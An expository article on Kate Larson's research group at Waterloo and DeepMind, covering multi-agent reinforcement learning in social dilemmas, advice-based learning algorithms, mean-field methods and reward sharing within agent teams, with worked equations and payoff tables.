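# Kate Larson's group on multi-agent reinforcement learning and social dilemmas

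## Social dilemmas among learning agents, and who did the work

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment, and each agent's reward can depend on the others' actions. Kate Larson, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada and a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has studied it with students and colleagues. Much of their work concerns whether agents that each learn to raise their own reward will come to cooperate. They often do not in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate.

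### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it learns from experience a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It aims to maximize the total of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

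One widely used method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After every step the agent moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q in the next state]

Here r is the reward the agent just received. In large environments a neural network stores the estimates, and some other methods adjust the policy directly.

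The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It consists of states, a joint action at each step (one action from every agent), random transitions that depend on the state and the joint action, and a reward for each agent. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) sort these games by their rewards: all agents receive the same reward, one side's gain is the other's loss, or motives are mixed, as in social dilemmas.

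The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to treat each as if it were alone. An independent learner learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards, with no central trainer, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning converges to the right values under certain conditions for a single agent with finitely many states and actions, but the proof assumes an environment with fixed rules. When the other agents are also learning, the environment keeps changing, and an estimate that was accurate earlier in training can become wrong. Du and colleagues report that this hurts performance. Agents could instead learn about joint actions, but there are soon too many to manage: if each agent has nine actions, two agents have 81 joint actions and six have 531,441.

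### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, is named after a story about two suspects, which DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* retells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve two years instead of one.

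Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, use a version with a cost and a benefit. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1, one player's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 0 |

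If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so both players defect and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

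In either column, a player gains exactly c by defecting, whatever the benefit b is. Raising b to 50 would make mutual defection far more wasteful without changing either player's incentive to defect.

A learning agent can come to defect without any of this reasoning. If it meets partners at random, its average payoff will be 1 higher from defecting than from cooperating, whatever share of them cooperate, and its estimates will shift to favor defection. Repeated play can change this for players who remember each other, since each can respond to defection by defecting. An independent learner with no record of its partner's past actions cannot respond in this way.

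### Dilemmas that take many steps

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing one of two options. Real cooperation takes time and comes in degrees, and an agent may have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) models these features with sequential social dilemmas, which play out over many steps and treat cooperation as a way of behaving. The authors all worked at DeepMind. Larson was not a co-author but co-edited the conference proceedings that included the paper.

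Their test for such a dilemma reduces the game to a small payoff table. The researcher takes some policies that count as cooperative and others that count as defecting, plays them against each other many times and averages the total rewards. This gives four numbers: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R (greed) and P > S (fear) also holds. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has R = 4, P = 0, T = 5 and S = −1, so it meets every condition, including both greed and fear.

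Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Either can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no direct reward, but removing them leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million training steps, agents trained with scarce apples or long removals fired often, while agents trained with plentiful apples fired much less. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture gives a larger reward when both are close by. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger or the radius that counted as close was wider.

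Both games could reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma on paper, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The authors' explanation is that extra capacity goes to whichever behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering that is aiming at a moving rival rather than picking apples, and in Wolfpack it is hunting together rather than alone. The results show that payoffs alone, which don't include this difference in difficulty, do not determine whether learners will cooperate. They are thin evidence for a general law about capable agents, since they come from two players and two small network sizes.

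### Cleanup

Cooperation in Gathering means leaving the other player alone, and a player gives up little by doing so when apples are plentiful. Cooperation takes more effort in Cleanup, the sequential game that matters most for the work of Larson's group. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the game. Apples grow in an orchard, and each is worth 1 to the agent that collects it. A river in a separate part of the map supplies the orchard with water. As waste builds up in the river, apples appear more slowly, and above a certain level of waste none grow. Every episode starts just past that level, so some agent has to clean the river before anyone can collect apples.

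Cleaning the river earns no reward. An agent that cleans gives up apples it could be collecting, and the apples its work produces appear later in the orchard, where any agent can take them. As long as some others clean, an agent does best to stay in the orchard and free-ride. If all of them do this, they all get nothing. The agents also face the problem of credit assignment, which is learning which action caused a reward. An agent eating an apple has little evidence that the cleaning it did a while ago helped produce it.

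Hughes and colleagues checked that Cleanup is a social dilemma by training groups of five in which some agents could not clean, and comparing the rewards of cleaners and free-riders as the number of cleaners changed. An individual got more reward from free-riding when enough others cleaned, but a group of cleaners did better than a group of free-riders. Ordinary independent learners failed at the game. It helped to penalize an agent for getting more reward than the others, a crude stand-in for guilt. Hughes and colleagues warned that the more obvious fix, training every agent on the group's total reward, also works poorly because of "lazy agents" that share in the reward without learning to contribute.

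Radke and colleagues used a version with six agents and episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees a 15-by-15 window of squares and has nine actions: five for moving or staying put, two for turning, one beam for cleaning and one for punishing. They used a different learning algorithm from Hughes and colleagues, but agents that learned only from their own rewards failed again. In the run they picked as typical, five of the six agents relied on a single agent to clean.

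The rules vary somewhat from paper to paper. The version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games, has seven players and a beam that removes whoever it hits for 50 steps. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), players earn one point for every two apples. The temptation is the same in every paper, but these differences mean that scores from different papers are not comparable. The difficulty also extends beyond this game. According to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, groups of reinforcement learning agents without central control generally have trouble discovering policies that exploit the gains from cooperation.

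### The argument for cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which Larson wrote with seven others, argued for making such problems a field of their own. It proposed a research programme on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It objected that AI researchers had put most of their effort into the intelligence of individuals, and that their famous multi-agent successes, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, came from games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are mathematically convenient, and optimal play comes with guarantees, but they give an agent no opportunity to learn to cooperate.

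Dafoe and colleagues wanted research to move towards social dilemmas, and offered two pieces of evidence that the field paid too much attention to pure conflict. First, if two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. This is weaker evidence about the world, where some of these games may come up much more often than others; they say only that they believe pure conflict is rare there too. Second, they surveyed citations, using keywords as a rough guide to each paper's subject. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

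They distinguished this programme from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system want what its human principal intends. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the person's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI takes each party's preferences as given and addresses the "horizontal" problem among several parties who all count. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2020 paper and its 2021 successor as research on cooperation between agents, but the teams of language models it studies pursue one shared goal, so they face no social dilemma.

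Larson and five co-authors followed with a comment in *Nature* in May 2021. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, so researchers have to work on it directly. In the university's *Q&A with Kate Larson about co-operative AI*, Larson traced the neglect of cooperation to researchers' habit, since the 1950s, of picturing an agent alone with its environment. She said this simplification was sensible while agents lacked basic skills, but self-driving cars will share the road. For example, a car blocking a lane while it waits for a parking space needs some way to let others pass without losing the space to one of them. Larson also conceded that "cooperation" is a vague term and that measuring progress would be very difficult.

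The 2020 paper lists four things cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions (shared rules and norms). In the lecture slides *Cooperative AI*, Larson classes the Waterloo experiments on teams as work on institutions. This classification fits because a rule about who shares rewards with whom changes what each agent has reason to learn.

### Larson and two doctoral projects

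Reinforcement learning is only one part of Larson's research, and she came to it fairly late. Her curriculum vitae records a 2004 doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University on mechanism design for computationally limited agents. Mechanism design is the study of rules, such as those for auctions, that lead self-interested participants to a good collective result. Limited computation matters because a bidder may have to work just to find out what an item is worth to it. Larson joined Waterloo in 2004 and DeepMind in 2019. Most of her publications concern game theory and social choice, the theory of voting and other collective decisions. The Vector Institute's profile *Kate Larson* lists much the same current interests, along with cooperative AI.

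Larson's curriculum vitae lists 17 doctoral students, two of whom did most of the work on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Sriram Subramanian was a doctoral student from 2018 to 2022, supervised by Larson and Mark Crowley of Waterloo's department of electrical and computer engineering. Subramanian's thesis, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Large Complex Environments* (Ganapathi Subramanian, 2022), covers learning from advisors, which are outside sources whose recommendations may be poor, and mean-field methods, which replace the separate actions of many other agents with their average. Larson co-wrote two papers on advisors with Subramanian. Her publication list has none on mean-field methods, so she supervised that half of the thesis but did not co-write papers from it. Subramanian now holds a Canada Research Chair in artificial intelligence (Carleton University, *Sriram Subramanian*).

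Larson and Tim Brecht supervised David Radke's doctorate from 2019 to 2023. In *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, Radke studied what happens in social dilemmas when agents share rewards within teams. Larson's part is easier to see here because she and Brecht co-authored all three conference papers on teams that came out of the project in 2022 and 2023.

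## 2008 to 2023: learning among many agents, and learning from advice

### Testing a mediator's advice

Larson was working on learning among several agents long before the two doctoral projects. Hines and Larson (2008), in *Learning when to take advice*, studied agents that play the same game again and again and receive suggestions from a mediator. Greg Hines was Larson's student at the time. The mediator knows every agent's payoffs and has no stake in the game, but it may have coding errors or too little memory, and no agent has to obey it. Each agent therefore needs its own way to check the advice. (In a short companion paper, Hines and Larson (2008), in *Using Adaptive Consultation of Experts to Improve Convergence Rates in Multiagent Learning*, asked whether identical agents can learn a Nash equilibrium by playing each other repeatedly.)

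Useful advice here means a correlated equilibrium. The mediator draws a joint action from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can expect to gain by departing from any suggestion it might receive, as long as the others follow theirs. Take the paper's example game, with the row player's payoff first:

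| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 2, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 2 | 1, 0 |

Suppose the mediator tosses a coin and suggests either Top and Right or Bottom and Left. A row player that hears "Top" knows that the column player has heard "Right", so it gets 2 by obeying and 1 by switching. Obeying is also better after each of the other three suggestions, and each player gets 3.5 on average.

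No such advice can produce cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent advised to cooperate still gains by defecting, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

The test of Hines and Larson has two stages. An agent first checks the announced distribution against its own payoffs. If some suggestion would leave it worse off than another action, it ignores the mediator and plays a randomly chosen strategy until the test ends. Otherwise it follows the advice and watches whether the others do the same. It cannot see their payoffs or suggestions, but it can see their actions, so it counts how often each joint action occurs and calculates Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

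T = sum over joint actions of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

If T is large, someone has probably stopped following the mediator, and the agent returns to its own learning algorithm. Agents that reject the advice play at random because their dissent would be hidden if their actions happened to match the announced frequencies, and random play makes such a match unlikely.

In the worked example, the agents accept a 10% chance of error, and the test takes about 2,100 rounds. T is 4.68, below the threshold of 6.25, so both agents keep following the mediator's advice. When the mediator announces a distribution that the column player has reason to reject, the row player's T is in the thousands. The distribution that passed gives each player an average payoff of only about 1.67, less than half of what the coin toss gives. An agent can use the test to check whether the advice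 is stable, but the mediator is responsible for choosing a good equilibrium.

Because any single test can be wrong, Hines and Larson repeat it with ever stricter settings and prove that the agents reach a wrong conclusion only finitely many times. The agents converge to the advice if it is a correlated equilibrium, and otherwise their long-run average payoff is no worse than if they had always ignored it. The proof requires all agents to test on the same schedule, the mediator to keep the same distribution throughout, and each agent's learning algorithm to restart after every test. The game also has no changing state, and Hines and Larson named stochastic games and Q-learning as a possible next step.

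### Replacing the others with their average

With 100 agents and five actions each, there are 5^100 joint actions, or about 8 × 10^69. Mean-field methods avoid treating each joint action separately by averaging the other agents' actions. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) builds on a mean-field method that Yaodong Yang and colleagues published in 2018.

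The first is the assumption that the value of a joint action to agent j is an average of terms that each involve only one neighbour k.

Q_j(s, all actions) = average over k of Q_j(s, a_j, a_k)

The second step is to write each action as a list of zeros with a single 1, so the second of five actions is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The average of the neighbours' lists, ā, gives the fraction of neighbours taking each action. Each neighbour's action equals ā plus a deviation δ_k.

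The third step expands each term around ā with Taylor's theorem:

Q_j(s, a_j, a_k) = Q_j(s, a_j, ā) + slope × δ_k + remainder

The deviations add up to zero, so the slope terms cancel in the average over k. Dropping the remainder leaves

Q_j(s, all actions) ≈ Q_j(s, a_j, ā)

The value now depends on the state, the agent's own action and five fractions, however many agents there are. With 99 others, ā can take about 4.4 million values, compared with 5^99 combinations of separate actions, and a neural network can treat similar averages alike. The agent's learning update is much like that of ordinary Q-learning. It cannot know ā until everyone has acted, so it chooses its action using the previous average.

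### One average for each type

A single average of the other agents' actions is a poor summary when those agents differ. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues give an example in which an agent with four neighbours must spin up or down. It gets a reward of 2 for matching its left and top neighbours when those two agree, and −2 for matching its right and bottom neighbours when those two agree. In one situation, the first pair spins up and the second pair spins down, so the agent should spin up. In the other, the pairs' directions are reversed, so it should spin down. The average is the same in both situations because two neighbours spin up and two spin down. After meeting the first situation twice, an agent that sees only this average wrongly spins up in the second as well. With a separate average for each pair, it can learn a different value for each situation.

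The 2020 method therefore sorts the other agents into types and keeps an average for each. If ε is a limit on how far agents' actions lie, on average, from the mean of their type, and L measures how sharply the slope of Q can change, the error in the value is at most ½ × L × ε. The usual Taylor bound uses the squared deviation, so this form is guaranteed only for deviations of up to 1. Merging two types raises the limit on the deviation by the distance between each type's mean and the overall mean. In the spinning example, the deviation is zero within each pair and about 0.71 around the overall average. Adding types never reduces accuracy, but giving each agent its own type brings back the problem of scale.

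This bound covers only the Taylor step and relies on the first assumption. That assumption is doubtful in Cleanup, where no apples grow above a certain level of waste. The effect of one more cleaner can therefore depend on how many others are cleaning, which a sum of one-to-one effects cannot express. A network that takes the average as its input might still learn the threshold, but the bound would not apply.

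Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the multi-type method in three battle games with hundreds of agents. In the first, four teams of 72 fought, and the team with the most survivors won. Each team had trained with a different algorithm: the multi-type method, one of two single-average methods, or independent Q-learning. The multi-type team won about 60% of 1,000 games, where four equal teams would win 25% each. It also did best in a second game that added a contest for food. In the third, with predators and prey, the agents had to infer one another's types by clustering recent actions. In this game, the multi-type method was no better than the others for the first 600 or so training episodes, and its final lead was smaller.

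The third result is more convincing because the algorithms took turns playing predators and prey. In the first game, each algorithm kept the same team throughout, and the multi-type team had learned to prefer attacking the team whose algorithm had done worst in training. Some of the 60% may come from that pairing. The games also avoid the problem of free-riding. In the first, each team trained on the sum of its members' rewards, so teammates had no conflicting interests.

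Ganapathi Subramanian, Matthew Taylor, Mark Crowley and Pascal Poupart dropped further assumptions in two later papers. In *Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent no longer needs to observe the whole population's average and instead estimates it from the agents it can see. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2022) drops the assumption that all agents are interchangeable and learn the same policy. Larson's only link to the three mean-field papers is the thesis she co-supervised. According to her curriculum vitae, it won the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's award for the best doctoral dissertation.

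Other researchers have since worked out how much experience such learning needs. In *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games is not Statistically Harder than Single-Agent RL*, Huang, He and Krause (2024) consider a learner that has a list of candidate models of its environment, one of which is correct. If the environment responds smoothly to changes in the population, finding a Nash equilibrium takes no more data than solving a set of single-agent problems, whose number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a million candidates, that number is on the order of 14. They extend the result to several types of agents. Their averages describe which states the agents are in, whereas the 2020 paper averages actions. The result concerns the amount of data needed, not the computing time.

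None of this helps an agent work out whom to cooperate with. An average can show an agent in Cleanup that one neighbour in five is cleaning, but not which one, so the agent cannot reward the cleaner or punish a particular free-rider. Separate averages for each type would help only if the types happened to divide the agents that clean from those that do not.

### Learning faster with an imperfect advisor

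The work on advice that Larson did co-write returns to small groups. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies stochastic games, which Hines and Larson had left for later. Larson is the third of four authors, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2022. The paper addresses the problem that agents need enormous amounts of experience and at first behave almost randomly, perhaps dangerously. Many fields already have rough methods that could guide them. Firefighters, for example, use physics-based models of how wildfires spread, although one widely used model does badly in extreme downslope winds. Most earlier methods for learning from such sources assumed a near-perfect expert, a single learner or demonstrations recorded in advance.

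The first of the paper's two main algorithms, ADMIRAL-DM (for "decision making"), uses advice to choose actions. At each step an agent takes the advisor's suggestion with probability ε′ and a random action with probability ε. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value, given what it predicts the others will do. Both probabilities shrink during training, so the agent ends up relying on its own estimates. It updates them as follows:

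new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Here a is the joint action in state s, and a′ is the joint action in the next state s′. The formula has no term for the advisor, which affects learning only through the actions the agents try.

To predict the others, each agent keeps a copy of everyone's estimates. This requires seeing everyone's actions and rewards during training, so the agents are not independent learners. The method also scales poorly with the number of agents, a problem that mean-field methods avoid. With six agents and nine actions each, as in Cleanup, a table would need about 3.2 million entries for every state. Neural networks make larger games manageable, and another version of the algorithm needs information about the others only during training.

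The second algorithm, ADMIRAL-AE ("advisor evaluation"), measures how good an advisor is before anyone relies on it. It replaces the last term of the update with the value of following the advisor:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × expected Q in s′ if all agents follow the advisor]

In the paper's example, two agents have two actions each, and only one of the four joint actions has a value so far, 1.8. The advisor recommends each action with probability one half, so following the advice has an expected value of a quarter of 1.8, or 0.45. With a reward of 2 and α and γ both set to 0.9, the new estimate is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 0.45), or about 2.34.

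The evaluation then sets the starting value of ε′:

starting ε′ = (reward with this advisor − reward with a random advisor) / (highest possible reward − reward with a random advisor)

In a small maze, the best of four advisors earned 3,560 in total, a random one earned 930 and the maximum was 3,800. On a scale from 0 for the random advisor to 1 for the maximum, the best advisor scored 0.92, which was rounded up to 1, and the second-best scored 0.3.

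### How well the advice worked

In Pommerman, a game in which players try to kill each other with bombs, a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss or draw gives −1, with no rewards before the end. After 50,000 training games, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues had the agents play 10,000 more with no advice and no further learning. ADMIRAL-DM beat DQN, a standard single-agent method without an advisor, and two methods that learn from demonstrations, DQfD and CHAT. In Pursuit, where eight agents chase 30 evaders, it also outperformed its own advisor, a previously trained DQN agent. A variant outperformed its advisor in Waterworld, a game with continuous movement. That advisor had been trained with PPO, another standard method.

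These comparisons don't isolate the effect of advice, because ADMIRAL-DM also tracks other agents' actions, while the competing methods treat those agents as part of the environment. A separate experiment isolated it by varying ADMIRAL-DM's advisor and the starting value of ε′, including zero, against a common opponent. Even the third-best advisor gave considerably better results than none. Random advice made the agent lose at first, but it recovered, sometimes slowly, as the advisor's influence faded. With the heaviest reliance on random advice, its total score still trailed its opponent's after 300,000 games. Bad advice did more harm in a harder version of the game with two players on each side.

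### What the guarantees promise

The paper proves that both algorithms converge if agents try every action in every state infinitely often, rewards are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. For ADMIRAL-AE, the advisor must also settle on a fixed recommendation in each state. The algorithm's estimates then end up within a bounded distance of the values in a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is weak, because bounded rewards keep any advisor's values within some finite distance of the equilibrium values. More usefully, the estimates settle on the advisor's own value. In the maze, the measured error fell almost to zero after about 2,000 episodes.

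ADMIRAL-DM converges to the Nash values, however bad the advisor, because the advice eventually stops. The proof assumes that agents explore forever but become greedy in the limit. It also assumes that every one-step game that arises during learning has an equilibrium that either gives every agent its highest possible payoff or is a saddle point, where no agent gains by deviating alone and no agent loses when the others deviate. The authors call this equilibrium condition strong and report that learning converges in practice without it. The multi-type mean-field paper relies on the same condition.

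Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a saddle point, because a defector loses by switching to cooperation and gains if the other player switches. The theorem's condition therefore does not rule out social dilemmas. In this one, a good advisor would only help the agents reach mutual defection sooner. An advisor that recommended cooperation might sustain it for a while, but each agent would still earn more by defecting and would rely more on its own estimates as the advice faded. The experiments do not test this, since none of the games is a social dilemma like Cleanup.

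*Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the same four authors, removes the earlier paper's limit of one advisor per agent. Agents learn which of several advisors to trust in each state, so they can combine advisors with different strengths. This makes advice more useful for learning, but it doesn't change each agent's reward, so the reason to free-ride remains.

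## 2022 and 2023: agents that share rewards in teams

Larson's project with David Radke and Tim Brecht changed the agents' rewards themselves. In the model that Radke and colleagues presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2022, the researcher divides a population into teams before training starts, and each agent belongs to one team. After every step, each member learns from the team reward:

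team reward = sum of the members' own rewards / number of members

If three teammates get 5, 2 and −1, each learns from a reward of 2. Nothing else about the learning changes. Teammates don't share observations or neural networks, and nobody assigns them tasks, so they remain independent learners.

Radke and colleagues studied agents divided into teams, where teammates have a common interest but agents on different teams do not. These cases fall between putting everyone on one team, which gives all agents the same reward and removes the dilemma, and giving every team one member, which leaves the dilemma unchanged. The idea came from organizational psychology, which studies how people work in "teams of teams". Most recent AI research on teams had pitted teams against each other or given everyone a common objective.

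### Thirty agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The first experiments used 30 agents. In each episode, every agent was paired with a partner who was equally likely to come from any team, so with five teams it had a one in five chance of meeting a teammate. The agent saw its partner's team, but not which member the partner was or what the partner did. The agent then cooperated or defected, received its team reward and updated a Q-learning network.

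Radke and colleagues set the cost of cooperating, c, at 1 and the benefit to the partner, b, at 2, 5 or 10. They tried six team structures, from two teams of 15 to fifteen teams of two, along with one team of 30 and 30 agents on their own. Each run lasted a million episodes, and they repeated it five times.

Agents in every team structure earned more than the lone agents. When b was 5 or 10, agents in all six structures earned about as much as the single team of 30. When b was 2, they earned less as teams became smaller and teammates met less often.

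In the runs with five teams of six, the difference came from how agents treated outsiders. Agents learned almost at once to cooperate with teammates, whatever the benefit b. They defected against outsiders when b was 2 but cooperated with them when b was 5, even though teams shared no rewards with outsiders. The other team structures gave similar results when b was 5 or 10.

### When does cooperation pay?

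To see whether this was surprising, Radke and colleagues worked out when an agent gains by cooperating if it does not yet know its partner's team. Let ν be the chance that the partner is a teammate. Their calculation splits the joint payoff of two teammates equally between them. Cooperating with a teammate adds b − c to the joint payoff, so the agent's half grows by (b − c)/2. Cooperating with an outsider costs c. On average, cooperation pays if

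ν × (b − c)/2 − (1 − ν) × c ≥ 0

which simplifies to

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c)

By this condition, the agents had an incentive to defect in 13 of the 18 settings (six team structures with three benefits each). The paper relies on the condition for its main claim about the Prisoner's Dilemma, that teams lead agents to cooperate despite incentives to defect.

The learners' actual rewards lead to a different condition, which is not in the paper. Agents average their payoffs over the whole team, not just over the two who meet. In a team of n, cooperating with a teammate raises the team reward by (b − c)/n, and cooperating with an outsider lowers it by c/n. The published condition divides the gain but leaves the loss whole. Dividing both gives

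ν × (b − c)/n − (1 − ν) × c/n ≥ 0

The team size cancels, and the condition becomes

ν ≥ c/b

Defection now pays in 9 settings instead of 13. The table counts ties as cooperation, as Radke and colleagues do.

| Benefit b | Published threshold for ν | Settings where defection pays | Recalculated threshold for ν | Settings where defection pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 6 of 6 | 0.50 | 5 of 6 |
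| 5 | 0.33 | 4 of 6 | 0.20 | 3 of 6 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 3 of 6 | 0.10 | 1 of 6 |

In the runs with five teams of six and b = 5, the incentives to cooperate and to defect are exactly equal, although the paper uses these runs to show cooperation against the incentive.

But neither condition describes the choice the learners faced, because they saw their partner's team before acting. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the team reward, and defecting on an outsider always raises it by c/n, regardless of the benefit or how often teammates meet. So in all 18 settings the best policy is to cooperate with teammates and defect on everyone else. Agents in the five teams of six learned this policy when b was 2 but not when b was 5. The published condition misstates the incentives, but the agents' cooperation with outsiders is, if anything, more surprising than the paper suggests.

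### Why cooperate with outsiders?

These agents can't reciprocate, because their policies depend only on the partner's team. An agent would raise its team's reward by switching to defection against outsiders, so universal cooperation is not an equilibrium among such policies. It was stable only in the sense that it persisted through a million episodes of training.

This looks like imperfect learning. In a team of six, defecting on an outsider raises the team reward by 1/6 whether b is 2 or 5, but the agents learned this incentive only when b was 2. Raising b to 5 changed the rest of their experience by increasing the gain from cooperating with a teammate from 1/6 to 4/6 and making payoffs vary more from one meeting to the next.

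In a follow-up paper, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) hypothesize two explanations: sharing reduces the variance of rewards, and meetings with teammates provide strong feedback in favour of cooperating. The second explanation fits the comparison above, since each agent uses one network for partners from every team, so learning to cooperate with teammates could also make it more cooperative with outsiders.

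Reduced variance is a less convincing explanation for why agents learn the right action. If payoffs vary independently, averaging six of them cuts the typical random variation by a factor of about 2.4, but it cuts the effect of an agent's own action by a factor of 6, so the small gain from defecting on an outsider becomes harder to notice.

A detail in Radke's thesis also suggests that the learning was imperfect. In five runs with 25 agents in five teams, only one agent learned to defect on outsiders, while the others kept cooperating. Radke attributes this to the agent's random starting point. Given the payoffs, though, only that agent had found the better policy for its team. A simple test of the imperfect-learning explanation would be to give agents a separate table of estimates for each team, so that what they learned about one team could not affect how they treated another.

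### Cleaners and pickers

Agents that share all rewards only have to learn one action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Cleanup they also have to work out who cleans the river and who picks the apples. Radke and colleagues trained six agents for 160 million steps and repeated each experiment eight times. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six, by 33% according to Radke's thesis. Six agents on their own did worst. The result was unexpected because earlier studies of Cleanup had found the highest rewards when agents learned from everyone's rewards.

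The smaller teams did best because of how they divided the work. In the single team of six, four agents usually cleaned and two picked apples, though in two of the eight runs three cleaned and three picked. With smaller teams, two of the six agents usually cleaned and four picked. Two cleaners were enough to keep apples growing, so the extra cleaners in the team of six were unnecessary. Radke and colleagues then varied how fast apples grow and the level of waste at which they stop growing. Two cleaners and four pickers remained the best split they found, and the smaller teams still did best.

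Members of the single team had no conflict of interest. Every one of them would have earned more if two of the cleaners had started picking apples, so their incentives were fine and their learning was at fault. It was also a different fault from the "lazy agents" that Hughes and colleagues had warned about, since too many agents were doing the unrewarded work. A better learning algorithm might close the gap. (Why large teams have this trouble is the subject of a third paper, Radke (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*.)

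High average rewards can hide large inequalities, so Radke and colleagues also measured equality as 1 minus the Gini index, where 1 means that all agents receive the same. The measure uses rewards after sharing and does not account for who does the work, so a single team scores 1 by definition. Both structures with smaller teams scored well, and higher than the lone agents, but three teams of two were less equal than two teams of three. With three pairs and only two cleaners, one pair can leave the cleaning to the other two pairs.

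Suppose, for example, that each of the four pickers collects 600 apples. The two pairs with a cleaner average 300 per member, and the pair with two pickers averages 600. Equality is then about 0.83, compared with 1 for two teams of three with one cleaner each. Free-riding therefore persists with three pairs, because the pair without a cleaner free-rides on the other two.

Earlier work by Kevin McKee and colleagues treated specialization in Cleanup as a drawback because it leaves some agents with more of the work. Radke and colleagues see it as agents finding their own roles, guided only by the team reward. Both descriptions fit, and whether the uneven work matters depends on whether anyone minds doing it. That is more of an issue in the mixed teams of people and machines that Radke and colleagues hope to study.

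### Sharing only part of the reward

Full sharing within a team is a strong assumption. Agents built by different companies, for example, may keep some interest in their own results. The follow-up paper, which appeared at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in 2023, therefore gives each agent a credo: a set of weights on its own reward (ψ), its team's reward (φ) and the whole population's reward (ω). The weights add up to 1, and the agent learns from

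credo reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team reward + ω × population reward

The team and population rewards are averages. A credo of (1, 0, 0) represents a purely self-interested agent, (0, 1, 0) the earlier model of teams, and (0, 0, 1) full common interest.

Radke and colleagues tested all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2 in Cleanup, with three teams of two agents. With each of the five best credos, agents earned at least 30% more than with full common interest. One of these credos gave a weight of 0.2 to the agent's own reward and 0.8 to the population's. The other four gave at least 0.6 to the team's.

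The table shows the average reward per agent for four credos. The middle columns, calculated from the formula, show the reward an agent receives for each apple, depending on who picks it.

| Credo (self, team, population) | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Outsider's apple | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
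| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |

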